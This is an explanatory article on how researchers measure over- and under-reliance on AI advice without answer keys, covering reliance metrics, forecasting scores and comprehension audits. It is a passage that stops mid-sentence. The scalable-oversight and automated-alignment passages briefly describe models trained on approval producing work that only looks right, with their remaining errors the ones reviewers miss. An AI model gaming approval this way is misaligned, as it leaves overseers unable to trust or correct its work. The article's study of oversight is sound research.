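# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI when nobody can check the answers

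## What appropriate reliance is and why measuring it needs an answer key

Appropriate reliance on AI means being able to tell whether an AI system's advice is right or wrong, and accepting or rejecting it accordingly. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it wherever a fallible machine makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it. They measure it by comparing people's decisions with the correct answers, which requires an answer key.

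The problem is older than today's AI. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and automated machinery, describes a malfunction in the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also describes paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Engineers call the crew's mistake misuse of automation and the mill operators' mistake disuse.

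Most experiments on AI advice use tasks with an answer key, such as naming the bird in a photograph, but much of the work people now give to AI has none. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about next year, and few organisations have the resources to check every line of a large program that an AI wrote.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is how the person behaves in response to the agent's advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is the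 best option available. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but turn down one particular recommendation.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured the gap between attitude and behaviour by comparing participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often each person followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which makes a questionnaire a poor substitute for a record of decisions.

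Appropriate reliance adds correctness to behaviour. Someone who follows every recommendation of an accurate system will get good results, but has shown no ability to separate its good advice from its bad advice. There are two ways to go wrong:

- Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong. Its rate is the share of the wrong advice that people accept.
- Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Its rate is the share of the right advice that people reject.

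A person can tell good advice from bad only if the AI's errors have a pattern the person can notice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when the errors are purely random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average than the person, and never follow it otherwise.

Some researchers would judge reliance by that kind of policy even where the errors do have a pattern. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes Fok and Weld's 2023 distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, but this is the one case in a hundred thousand where it is wrong. The decision is inappropriate under outcome grading, although most people would call it sensible. It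 is appropriate under strategy grading because the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

Strategy grading seems a fairer way to judge a single decision. It still needs an answer key, because it depends on knowing that the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, and those figures come from tasks that somebody has already marked. It also gives no credit to a person who spots the rare error. The measures below all grade outcomes.

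### The two-stage protocol

In the simplest experiment, people see a task together with the AI's advice, and the researcher records their answers. If the advice is right and the answer matches it, the researcher counts a success. But the person may have known the answer anyway, in which case the advice made no difference.

The two-stage protocol deals with this by having the person answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. The design comes from older psychology experiments in which one person, the "advisor", makes a recommendation and another, the "judge", makes the decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used it with 249 people and a set of logic questions. Each participant read a short passage and chose one of four options. They then saw the same question again, with the AI's choice shown beside their own, and could keep or change their answer.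 The researchers set the AI to be right on four questions in every six.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments in this field, describes how different groups of researchers label them. The table below gives two of those labellings. The older one is based only on the advice and the final answer, and the newer one comes from Schemmer and colleagues.

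| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Older label | Label in Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
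| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the person and the AI agree at the start. If the person keeps the same answer throughout, an observer can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they abandon an answer the AI has just confirmed, "reliance" probably isn't the right word for what they did. There is also an ethical reason for the narrower count. A person who gave up a correct answer because of the AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have been wrong anyway, but both count as over-reliance under the older labels.

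Anyone comparing published figures has to check how each study counted reliance. Passi and colleagues, for instance, use "correct AI reliance" for every case where a person ends up agreeing with correct advice, even if their first answer was already right. Someone who knows the subject well can therefore score highly without ever changing their mind.

### RAIR and RSR

From the four remaining rows Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, takes the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, takes the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept their own answer. In symbols:

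RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ ÷ Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ ÷ Σ IAᵢ

The index i runs over the tasks. CAᵢ is 1 if the first answer was wrong and the advice right, and 0 otherwise. CAIRᵢ is 1 if CAᵢ is 1 and the final answer was right. IAᵢ is 1 if the first answer was right and the advice wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if IAᵢ is 1 and the final answer was right. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect discrimination would score 1 on each. Computing any of these terms requires knowing which answers were right.

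Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI classified reviews with 86% accuracy, but the researchers picked the 16 test reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had weighed most in that verdict. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them. RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

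The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but the figures do not support that very well. In a genuine-or-fake task, anyone who does not keep their own answer has switched to the AI's, so an RSR of 71.9% means that participants without highlights gave up a correct answer 28.1% of the time. They gave up a wrong answer about as often, 29.6% of the time, so they kept many correct answers mainly because they seldom switched at all. Participants with highlights switched 38.9% of the time when the AI was right and 30.5% when it was wrong, which looks more like discrimination, but only a little.

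This is why the two ratios should be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with a higher RAIR than explanations that listed features, but also with a lower RSR than no explanation at all. Both estimates had wide intervals, but the pattern is what one would expect if examples made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

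A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement did not come from catching more errors. The researchers warned against interpreting it as a better ability to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones.

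### What is left when the key is gone

Suppose someone answers a long series of yes/no questions under the two-stage protocol and disagrees with the AI 40 times. Because the questions are yes/no, exactly one of the two is right each time, and we need the answer key to know which.

- In 30 cases the AI is right, and the person switches in 24 of them. RAIR is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8.
- In 10 cases the AI is wrong, and the person holds firm in 4 of them. RSR is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

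The person ends up with 28 correct answers out of 40. Switching every time would have given them 30, so choosing when to switch left them slightly worse off on these questions. They did show some discernment, since they switched more often when the AI was right (80% of cases) than when it was wrong (60%).

Both rates depend on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis list versions of over-reliance and under-reliance that divide the errors by all the disagreements. Both rates are then 6 ÷ 40, or 15%, and the person seems equally prone to each error. If we instead divide the over-reliance errors by the cases where the AI was wrong, and the under-reliance errors by the cases where it was right, the rates within these 40 cases are 60% and 20%. A manager who wanted to know whether this person would catch an AI's mistakes would need the 60% figure.

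Now take away the key. The researcher can still see that the person switched in 30 of 40 disagreements. He and colleagues call this the switch fraction, and here it is 0.75. It is a fair description of behaviour, but it fits many different pairs of RAIR and RSR, some of which are in this table:

| Cases where the AI was right | Switches when it was right | Switches when it was wrong | RAIR | RSR |
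|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row describes a person with perfect judgment. The last describes someone who gave up every correct answer they had and rejected every correction. Both switched 30 times. If R is the number of disagreements in which the AI was right, all the researcher has is one equation:

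30 = RAIR × R + (1 − RSR) × (40 − R)

It has three unknowns. Learning that the AI was right in 30 of the disagreements would remove one, but the scores could still be anywhere from RAIR 0.67 and RSR 0 to perfect on both. The AI's published accuracy is not enough to work out that number, because its accuracy on the questions where a person disagrees with it can be quite different from its overall accuracy.

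In tasks with more than two options, such as the logic questions that He and colleagues used, the person and the AI can choose different answers and both be wrong. Such cases count as disagreements in the switch fraction but belong in neither RAIR nor RSR.

### Where existing studies got their keys

Raees and Papangelis searched two research databases for work since 2018 and narrowed 729 results to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty of the 22 used the two-stage protocol, at least in part. Twenty worked with novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. The average experiment had about 309 participants. The tasks included solving mazes, classifying leaves, planning trips and approving loans.

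In these studies, researchers chose tasks that already had answer keys. For example, crowd workers had written the 400 fake hotel reviews to order, so the label for each review existed before the experiment began. Raees and Papangelis note that the field built its metrics mostly for classification, where the answer is fixed and the person either accepts the advice or rejects it. The text and code that newer AI systems produce often have no fixed answer to compare with. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They add that a user may accept one part of a long output and reject another, so neither "accept" nor "reject" describes the user's response to the whole output.

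The formulas are sound where the answers are fixed, but it is less clear how far the measured values apply to other settings. A RAIR of 30% among online participants who earned 12 cents for each correct verdict on a hotel review is weak evidence of how an engineer who has worked with an AI on one program for three months relies on it. Better evidence would have to come from people doing that kind of work, which usually has no answer key.

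### Four reasons a key is missing

The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A reference answer is what a study uses in its place to score people, and it may be wrong. An answer key is a set of reference answers. A study can lack one because the answers come later, checking is too expensive, experts disagree, or nobody can check yet.

Forecasting is the clearest case of an answer that comes later. The platform Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments for AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* records that one question in the spring 2026 round was what the average US price of regular gasoline would be in April 2026. The answer was $4.103, but nobody could have used it to score a forecast beforehand. Wilson (2026) published the next round's scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The wait can be much longer. The Forecasting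 Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports scores for forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, based on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Anyone studying how people use AI forecasts on such questions would face the same delay.

In a long software project, the obstacle to checking an AI's work is usually cost. The AI may write thousands of changes over several months. A good engineer with enough time could often find out whether each one does what it should, but hardly anyone will pay for that. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that once the AI outperforms its reviewer, the reviewer cannot judge every change, even with unlimited time. It proposes that people check the project's decisions and contracts, which are short and few, and that machines check each change against them.

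The difficulty of checking answers affects the people in the study as well as the researcher. Passi and colleagues report that when checking takes a lot of effort, users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an AI's output as signs that it is accurate. So over-reliance may be most likely on the tasks for which an answer key is hardest to build.

Experts may also disagree, and more time or money will not necessarily resolve the disagreement. Sometimes a correct answer exists, but specialists interpret the evidence differently. In other cases there may be no single correct answer, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a particular difficulty with personal and moral advice. If a researcher marks one answer to a moral dilemma as correct and scores people against it, the score measures how much they agree with the researcher.

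In research, AI can produce work that nobody can yet check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concerns the use of AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend. These agents may produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate. Optimisation makes this worse because it tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. An online summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, concludes that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks. This rules out the most obvious reference answer, a reviewer's judgement of whether the work is right.

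The reasons can overlap. A design decision in a software project may take a lot of work to assess today, and its full consequences may not be clear for two years. Researchers planning a study still have to identify the main reason, because waiting will provide the answer to a question about future petrol prices but not to a moral dilemma.

### Scalable oversight

The same difficulty is central to scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research that develops methods for people or weaker systems to supervise AI that outperforms them at the task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. If the model is trained on their approval, they may reward code that only looks right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists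 two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having several capable systems debate each other, but cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. A supervisor who approves or rejects an AI's work makes the same choice as a person who accepts or rejects its advice, so both can over-rely or under-rely on the AI. Researchers can already measure these two errors for an oversight method by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on tasks that experts can check afterwards.

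## Deciding what to measure and what behaviour alone can show

A researcher studying reliance has to choose which decisions to record. In a quiz this is easy, because the person either takes the AI's answer or gives another. At work, a person makes several choices about the same piece of AI output. A developer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands by itself, decides whether to hand over the task, which commands to allow, how much of the code to rewrite and whether to merge it into the project.

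People who are careful with one of these decisions may not be careful with another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking at it closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study that recorded only code reviews would have missed these approvals.

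Researchers also need to separate getting advice from using it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting game in which participants sometimes had to type a code to see an AI's recommendation. With a ten-character code and an eight-second limit, they tried in 42.0% of rounds and succeeded in 19.6%. If the researchers had counted every round without advice as a rejection, they would have included rounds in which participants wanted the advice but failed to enter the code in time.

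Researchers need to set a rule in advance for how to record edited output. A sensible one is to record decisions on the smallest piece that somebody could later mark as right or wrong, such as one claim in a report or one change to a program.

### Good decisions and the information behind them

Evaluators must next decide what a good decision would have been, given what the person could know. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome grading from strategy grading in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), and object to outcome grading because it depends on luck. Guo, Wu and colleagues add in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that outcome grading treats all mistakes alike. Following the AI when both answers are about equally likely to be right is a smaller error of judgement than following it against strong evidence.

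Their alternative is to compare the person with an imaginary decision-maker who uses the available information perfectly. The person has an answer of their own, sees the AI's answer and chooses between them. The framework has five quantities:

- γ, the reliance level, is how often the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ.
- R∅, the baseline, is the expected score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is higher.
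- R, the benchmark, is the expected score of the perfect decision-maker, who sees the task and both answers and picks the one more likely to be right.
- Rᵐ is the perfect decision-maker's expected score if they have to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- B is the person's own expected score.

Two losses follow from these:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R∅)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R∅)

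Reliance loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, while discrimination loss comes from relying on it in the wrong cases.

Ana, as we will call the person in the earlier example, disagreed with an AI on 40 yes/no questions, 30 of which the AI got right. Suppose a second person, Ben, disagreed with it on the same questions but followed it more often. Suppose also that 30 of the questions are familiar ones, where the AI is right 27 times, and the other ten are unusual ones, where it is right only 3 times. Always following the AI gives 30 correct answers, which is the baseline. Following it only on the familiar questions, and keeping one's own answer on the unusual ones, gives 27 + 7 = 34, which is the benchmark.

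| | Times they followed the AI | Correct answers | Best expected score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 28 | 34 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 36 | 30 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Ana follows the AI exactly as often as the perfect decision-maker would, but on the wrong questions. Her losses add up to more than 1, so she would have done better by always following the AI. Advice to trust the AI less would not help her, because she needs a way to recognise the unusual questions. Ben loses more from following the AI too often.

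Guo and colleagues compare overall rates, so they call Ben's problem over-reliance but would not use the word for Ana. By the usual measure, however, Ana's over-reliance is 60%.

The distinction changed the interpretation of an older experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on it too much. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than the perfect decision-maker would have, but this barely reduced their performance. Almost all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

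Another reanalysis found that in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' answers. Researchers can check for this design problem in a pilot study. When the benchmark barely exceeds the baseline, people have almost no room to show good judgement, and dividing by such a small gap makes both losses unstable.

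The benchmark is hard to estimate when every task is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues in effect assume that the perfect decision-maker knows the answer to every question in the data. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. Their more cautious estimate, which groups similar tasks, supported the same conclusions.

Of the five quantities, a researcher can compute only γ from behaviour alone.

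### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure without an answer key is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this includes coincidental matches. If a person and an AI each answer 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions even if the person never looks at the AI's answers.

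A high agreement rate can be good or bad, depending on how often the AI is right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot set to answer three of them correctly. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with this one, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Across all the questions, the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the chatbot was wrong, people also agreed with it more if it had a warm, emoji-filled style than if it had a neutral one. The researchers could detect this only because they knew which answers were wrong.

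Following an AI more often can even look like better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. When the screen showed that the two sources agreed, participants followed the AI more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Suppose people accept an extra 10 in every 100 recommendations from such an AI, without distinguishing right ones from wrong ones. On average 7.5 of those will be right and 2.5 wrong, so the number of appropriate decisions goes up by 5 solely because the AI is usually right.

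The switch rate, which He and colleagues call the switch fraction, avoids this problem by counting only disagreements. On yes/no questions it equals γ. It measures how readily people give way, but not whether they do so in the right cases, and a high rate can be ideal, as Ana's 75% was. The rate also depends on what people disagree with the AI about, so a fall may mean that they have become more stubborn or the remaining disagreements are harder.

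### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people often move only part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

WOA = (x₁ − x₀) ÷ (S − x₀)

Here x₀ is the first estimate, S is the advice and x₁ is the final estimate. If someone expects 400 applications to a grant programme, sees an AI forecast of 500 and revises their figure to 440, the weight is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had forecast 402 and the person had moved to 410, the weight would be 5.

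Liu and Sinchaisri used this measure in their forecasting game, which 69 people played as part of a university course. The players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as grant applications, before and after seeing advice. The screen attributed the advice to the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers beforehand, so the sources differed only in their labels. The researchers then summarised the same rounds in two ways.

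| Source of advice | Weight fitted to all rounds together | Average weight of advice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Reliance on the enterprise AI ranked highest when measured by the fitted weight and lowest when measured by the average. The fitted weight gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the person's first forecast. The average counts each person equally, leaves out rounds where the gap was under five units and cuts off values below 0 or above 1. None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant, and the sources appeared on different tasks in a fixed order. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think people preferred either AI or human advice, but it does show that researchers should choose the formula before they see the data.

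In rounds where both AI recommendations appeared, the fitted weights were 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on the person's own first forecast. The weights show how people combined the three numbers, but not whether they should have combined them that way.

The right weight on advice depends on how accurate the person and the adviser each are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, the best weight is v₀ ÷ (v₀ + vₛ), where v₀ is the variance of the person's errors and vₛ that of the adviser's. A weight of 0.65 is right if the person's error variance is about 1.9 times the adviser's. The weight people choose therefore shows, at most, how accurate they think the advice is, and a researcher needs the outcomes to find out whether they are correct.

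In some rounds of the last part of the game, for example, the researchers placed the enterprise AI's number as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the other side. The average of the two was exactly right, so the best weight on one's own forecast was zero. Nobody had told the participants this, and their final forecasts in the rounds analysed missed by 24.9 units on average. Giving some weight to their own view was reasonable given what they knew, even though it made the result worse.

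### Checking effort

A researcher can also record how much people check. Yazan and colleagues did this with a browser extension that logged every web page their participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether they checked, so checking seems to have been more a personal habit than a response to suspicious answers.

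Consulting another AI tool predicted people's accuracy, but the number of ordinary websites they visited did not. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. Searching the web would probably help more with ordinary questions. Even so, a count of pages visited shows only that someone looked, and they may have found the same mistake elsewhere.

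Surveys cover longer and more realistic work, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and likely bots. They classed approval without close review as a habit, not a mistake, because it can be reasonable for a familiar or harmless action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to report the habit (70%, against 43% of those who did not). This may be because they watch the agent as it works and interrupt it when something looks wrong, instead of studying each request. If so, counting careful approvals would underestimate how closely they supervise it.

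The kind of checking matters as well as the amount. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to the requests they approve. It also cites evidence that experienced developers treat code as correct once it passes its tests and an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. A log would record the developer opening the plan or running the tests, but neither action establishes whether the code is correct.

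### Tests of understanding

Half the developers in the survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An obvious response is to test whether people understand what they have accepted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes such tests for companies that use AI to develop new AI systems.

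An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting that works like a thesis defence. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to analyse the work or write their answers. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers do not know. The auditor grades what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since, and gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

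A company would audit only a sample of its team's work. If the team would fail on a share f of its work, n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if f is 25% and 90 if f is 5%.

The proposal also uses signs of declining attention to help decide where to look. In open-source projects from 224 organisations, human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines of code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level for code changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments may mean less attention, but they could also mean cleaner code, so the proposal treats such figures only as a reason to investigate.

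Measuring understanding comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance than counting clicks does, because a person who doesn't understand a piece of work will struggle to tell whether it is right. But an engineer could pass the audit by explaining precisely how a program works, while sharing the AI's mistaken assumption about what the program is for. Another could fail because they can't explain a correct program, which they accepted from a system with an excellent record. The proposal states that audits offer an early warning but do not make automated research safe, and it reports no real-world trials. A trial would need work with known errors, to test whether people who pass the audit catch more of them.

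### What acceptance and accuracy show together

Behaviour is more informative when the researcher knows the AI's overall accuracy, even without knowing which of its outputs were right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its errors and 33.3% if they override only its correct answers.

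The same reasoning puts limits on over-reliance. Let r be the share of all AI outputs that people accept and a the share that are right. Let o be over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and u under-reliance, the share of right outputs that they reject. Accepted outputs are either right or wrong, so:

r = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)o

Rearranging for o gives:

o = (r − a + au) ÷ (1 − a)

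We don't know u, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values, and remembering that o also has to lie between 0 and 1, gives the bounds:

max(0, (r − a) ÷ (1 − a)) ≤ o ≤ min(1, r ÷ (1 − a))

Suppose a team merges 90 of an agent's 100 code changes, and 80 of the 100 are right, so r = 0.9 and a = 0.8. The team must have merged at least 10 of the 20 wrong changes, so over-reliance is between 50% and 100%.

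Solving for u instead shows that under-reliance lies between max(0, (a − r) ÷ a) and min(1, (1 − r) ÷ a). The table shows both ranges for several combinations of a and r.

| Share accepted (r) | AI accuracy (a) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% to 100% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 80% to 100% | 0% to 1.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 0% to 100% | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 0% to 100% | 25% to 50% |
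| 10% | 80% | 0% to 50% | 87.5% to 100% |

The bounds on over-reliance are useful only when people accept more outputs than there are right ones, or fewer than there are wrong ones. Otherwise the bounds run from 0% to 100%. In the third row, 5% of the outputs are wrong and people reject 10%, so they may have caught every error or none. The bounds also cover wrong advice that matched what the person already thought, which RSR leaves out.

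The estimate of a is usually the weak point. In an experiment, the researchers can set a themselves, as Yazan and colleagues did. Elsewhere, the best approach is to have experts thoroughly check a random sample of the same outputs. If they check 100 and find 80 right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With r at 90%, the minimum over-reliance could then be from about 17% to 64%. The experts may also make mistakes, which would need a separate correction. If the researchers know which outputs in the sample people accepted, they should instead count how many of the wrong ones were accepted.

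The AI's record on similar past tasks is a weaker source, because the tasks or the system may have changed. A published benchmark score is weaker still. If a company relies on a benchmark that puts its agent's accuracy at 80%, but the agent is right 90% of the time on the company's own code, the minimum over-reliance in the example falls from 50% to zero.

### Choosing a reference answer

To get a rate instead of a range, researchers need reference answers for at least some of the cases. They should first check whether the outcome will be known in time. If it will, as with a forecast of next month's petrol price, they can use delayed resolution, recording people's decisions now and scoring them later. This works only if the outcome shows whether the advice was right. A code change that causes no trouble for six months, for example, may still contain a serious fault.

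If no useful outcome will arrive in time, researchers can next check whether they have correct work to alter. For example, they can put a fault into a copy of a well-tested program and see whether reviewers approve it. A planted error like this works only if the researchers have good reason to believe the original was right, so they can't use the method for most unanswered research questions.

Specialists may still be able to judge such work. Before paying for hundreds of cases to be judged, the researchers can check whether specialists agree by having several of them judge the same ten cases separately. If most of the verdicts match, an expert panel can supply the reference answers, although experts can agree and still be wrong. If the specialists remain divided after comparing their reasons, a majority vote will depend heavily on who was invited, and the researchers will need a way of scoring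 people that uses no reference answer.

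## Recording decisions now and scoring them when the outcome is known

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the gold standard for testing forecasters is to record their forecasts now and score them once the outcome is known. Nobody can look up or leak the answer beforehand because it doesn't exist yet.

The drawback of this method is that researchers must wait for the outcome. Many avoid the wait by backtesting, in which they ask an AI about past events and try to keep later information from it. Later information often gets through anyway. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, the search engine still returned pages about American politics, although the date had no such association until January 2021. Backtesting suits reliance studies even less, because the human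 participants may remember what happened.

### The procedure

Delayed resolution fits easily around the two-stage protocol. For each question, the researcher should:

1. Write the resolution rule, which names the exact outcome, the date and the source that will settle it. It should also cover awkward cases, such as a statistics office revising its figures.
2. Ask the person for a first answer before they see any advice, and save it with the time.
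3. Show the AI's advice and save all of it, along with the model version, its instructions and any web pages it used.
4. Ask for a final answer and save it with the time.
5. Wait until the date in the rule, without dropping questions or changing the scoring formula.
6. Score the first answer, the advice and the final answer against the outcome.

The time stamps matter because news can arrive between the two answers. If someone gives a first answer on Monday and a final one on Wednesday, an announcement on Tuesday may account for more of the improvement than the AI does. Collecting both answers in one sitting is safest.

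Researchers also have to keep the model the same throughout the study. If the provider updates it halfway through, some participants will get better advice than others. Most providers give each version a fixed name and leave it unchanged after release, so researchers can request a version by name. They can also generate the advice once and show everyone the same text, but participants then can't ask follow-up questions.

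If researchers record the person's and the AI's answers separately, they can later work out how well other ways of combining them would have done. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) did this in *The hybrid confirmation tree* with six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. Under their rule, a person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. A company could use the same kind of comparison to check whether showing people the AI's advice works better than having the person and the AI answer separately.

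### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so their answers are rarely just right or wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the person gave for "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes results from a 2024 benchmark on which the general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096. Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some questions are much easier than others.

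Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that petrol will cost more in three months. The AI's estimate is 80%, and the analyst raises theirs to 70%.

| Forecast | Probability of yes | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's first answer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| AI's advice | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Analyst's final answer | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If the price rises, following the advice improved the analyst's score by 0.27. If it doesn't, following the advice made it worse by 0.33.

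The score also rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance is q but states p, their expected score is:

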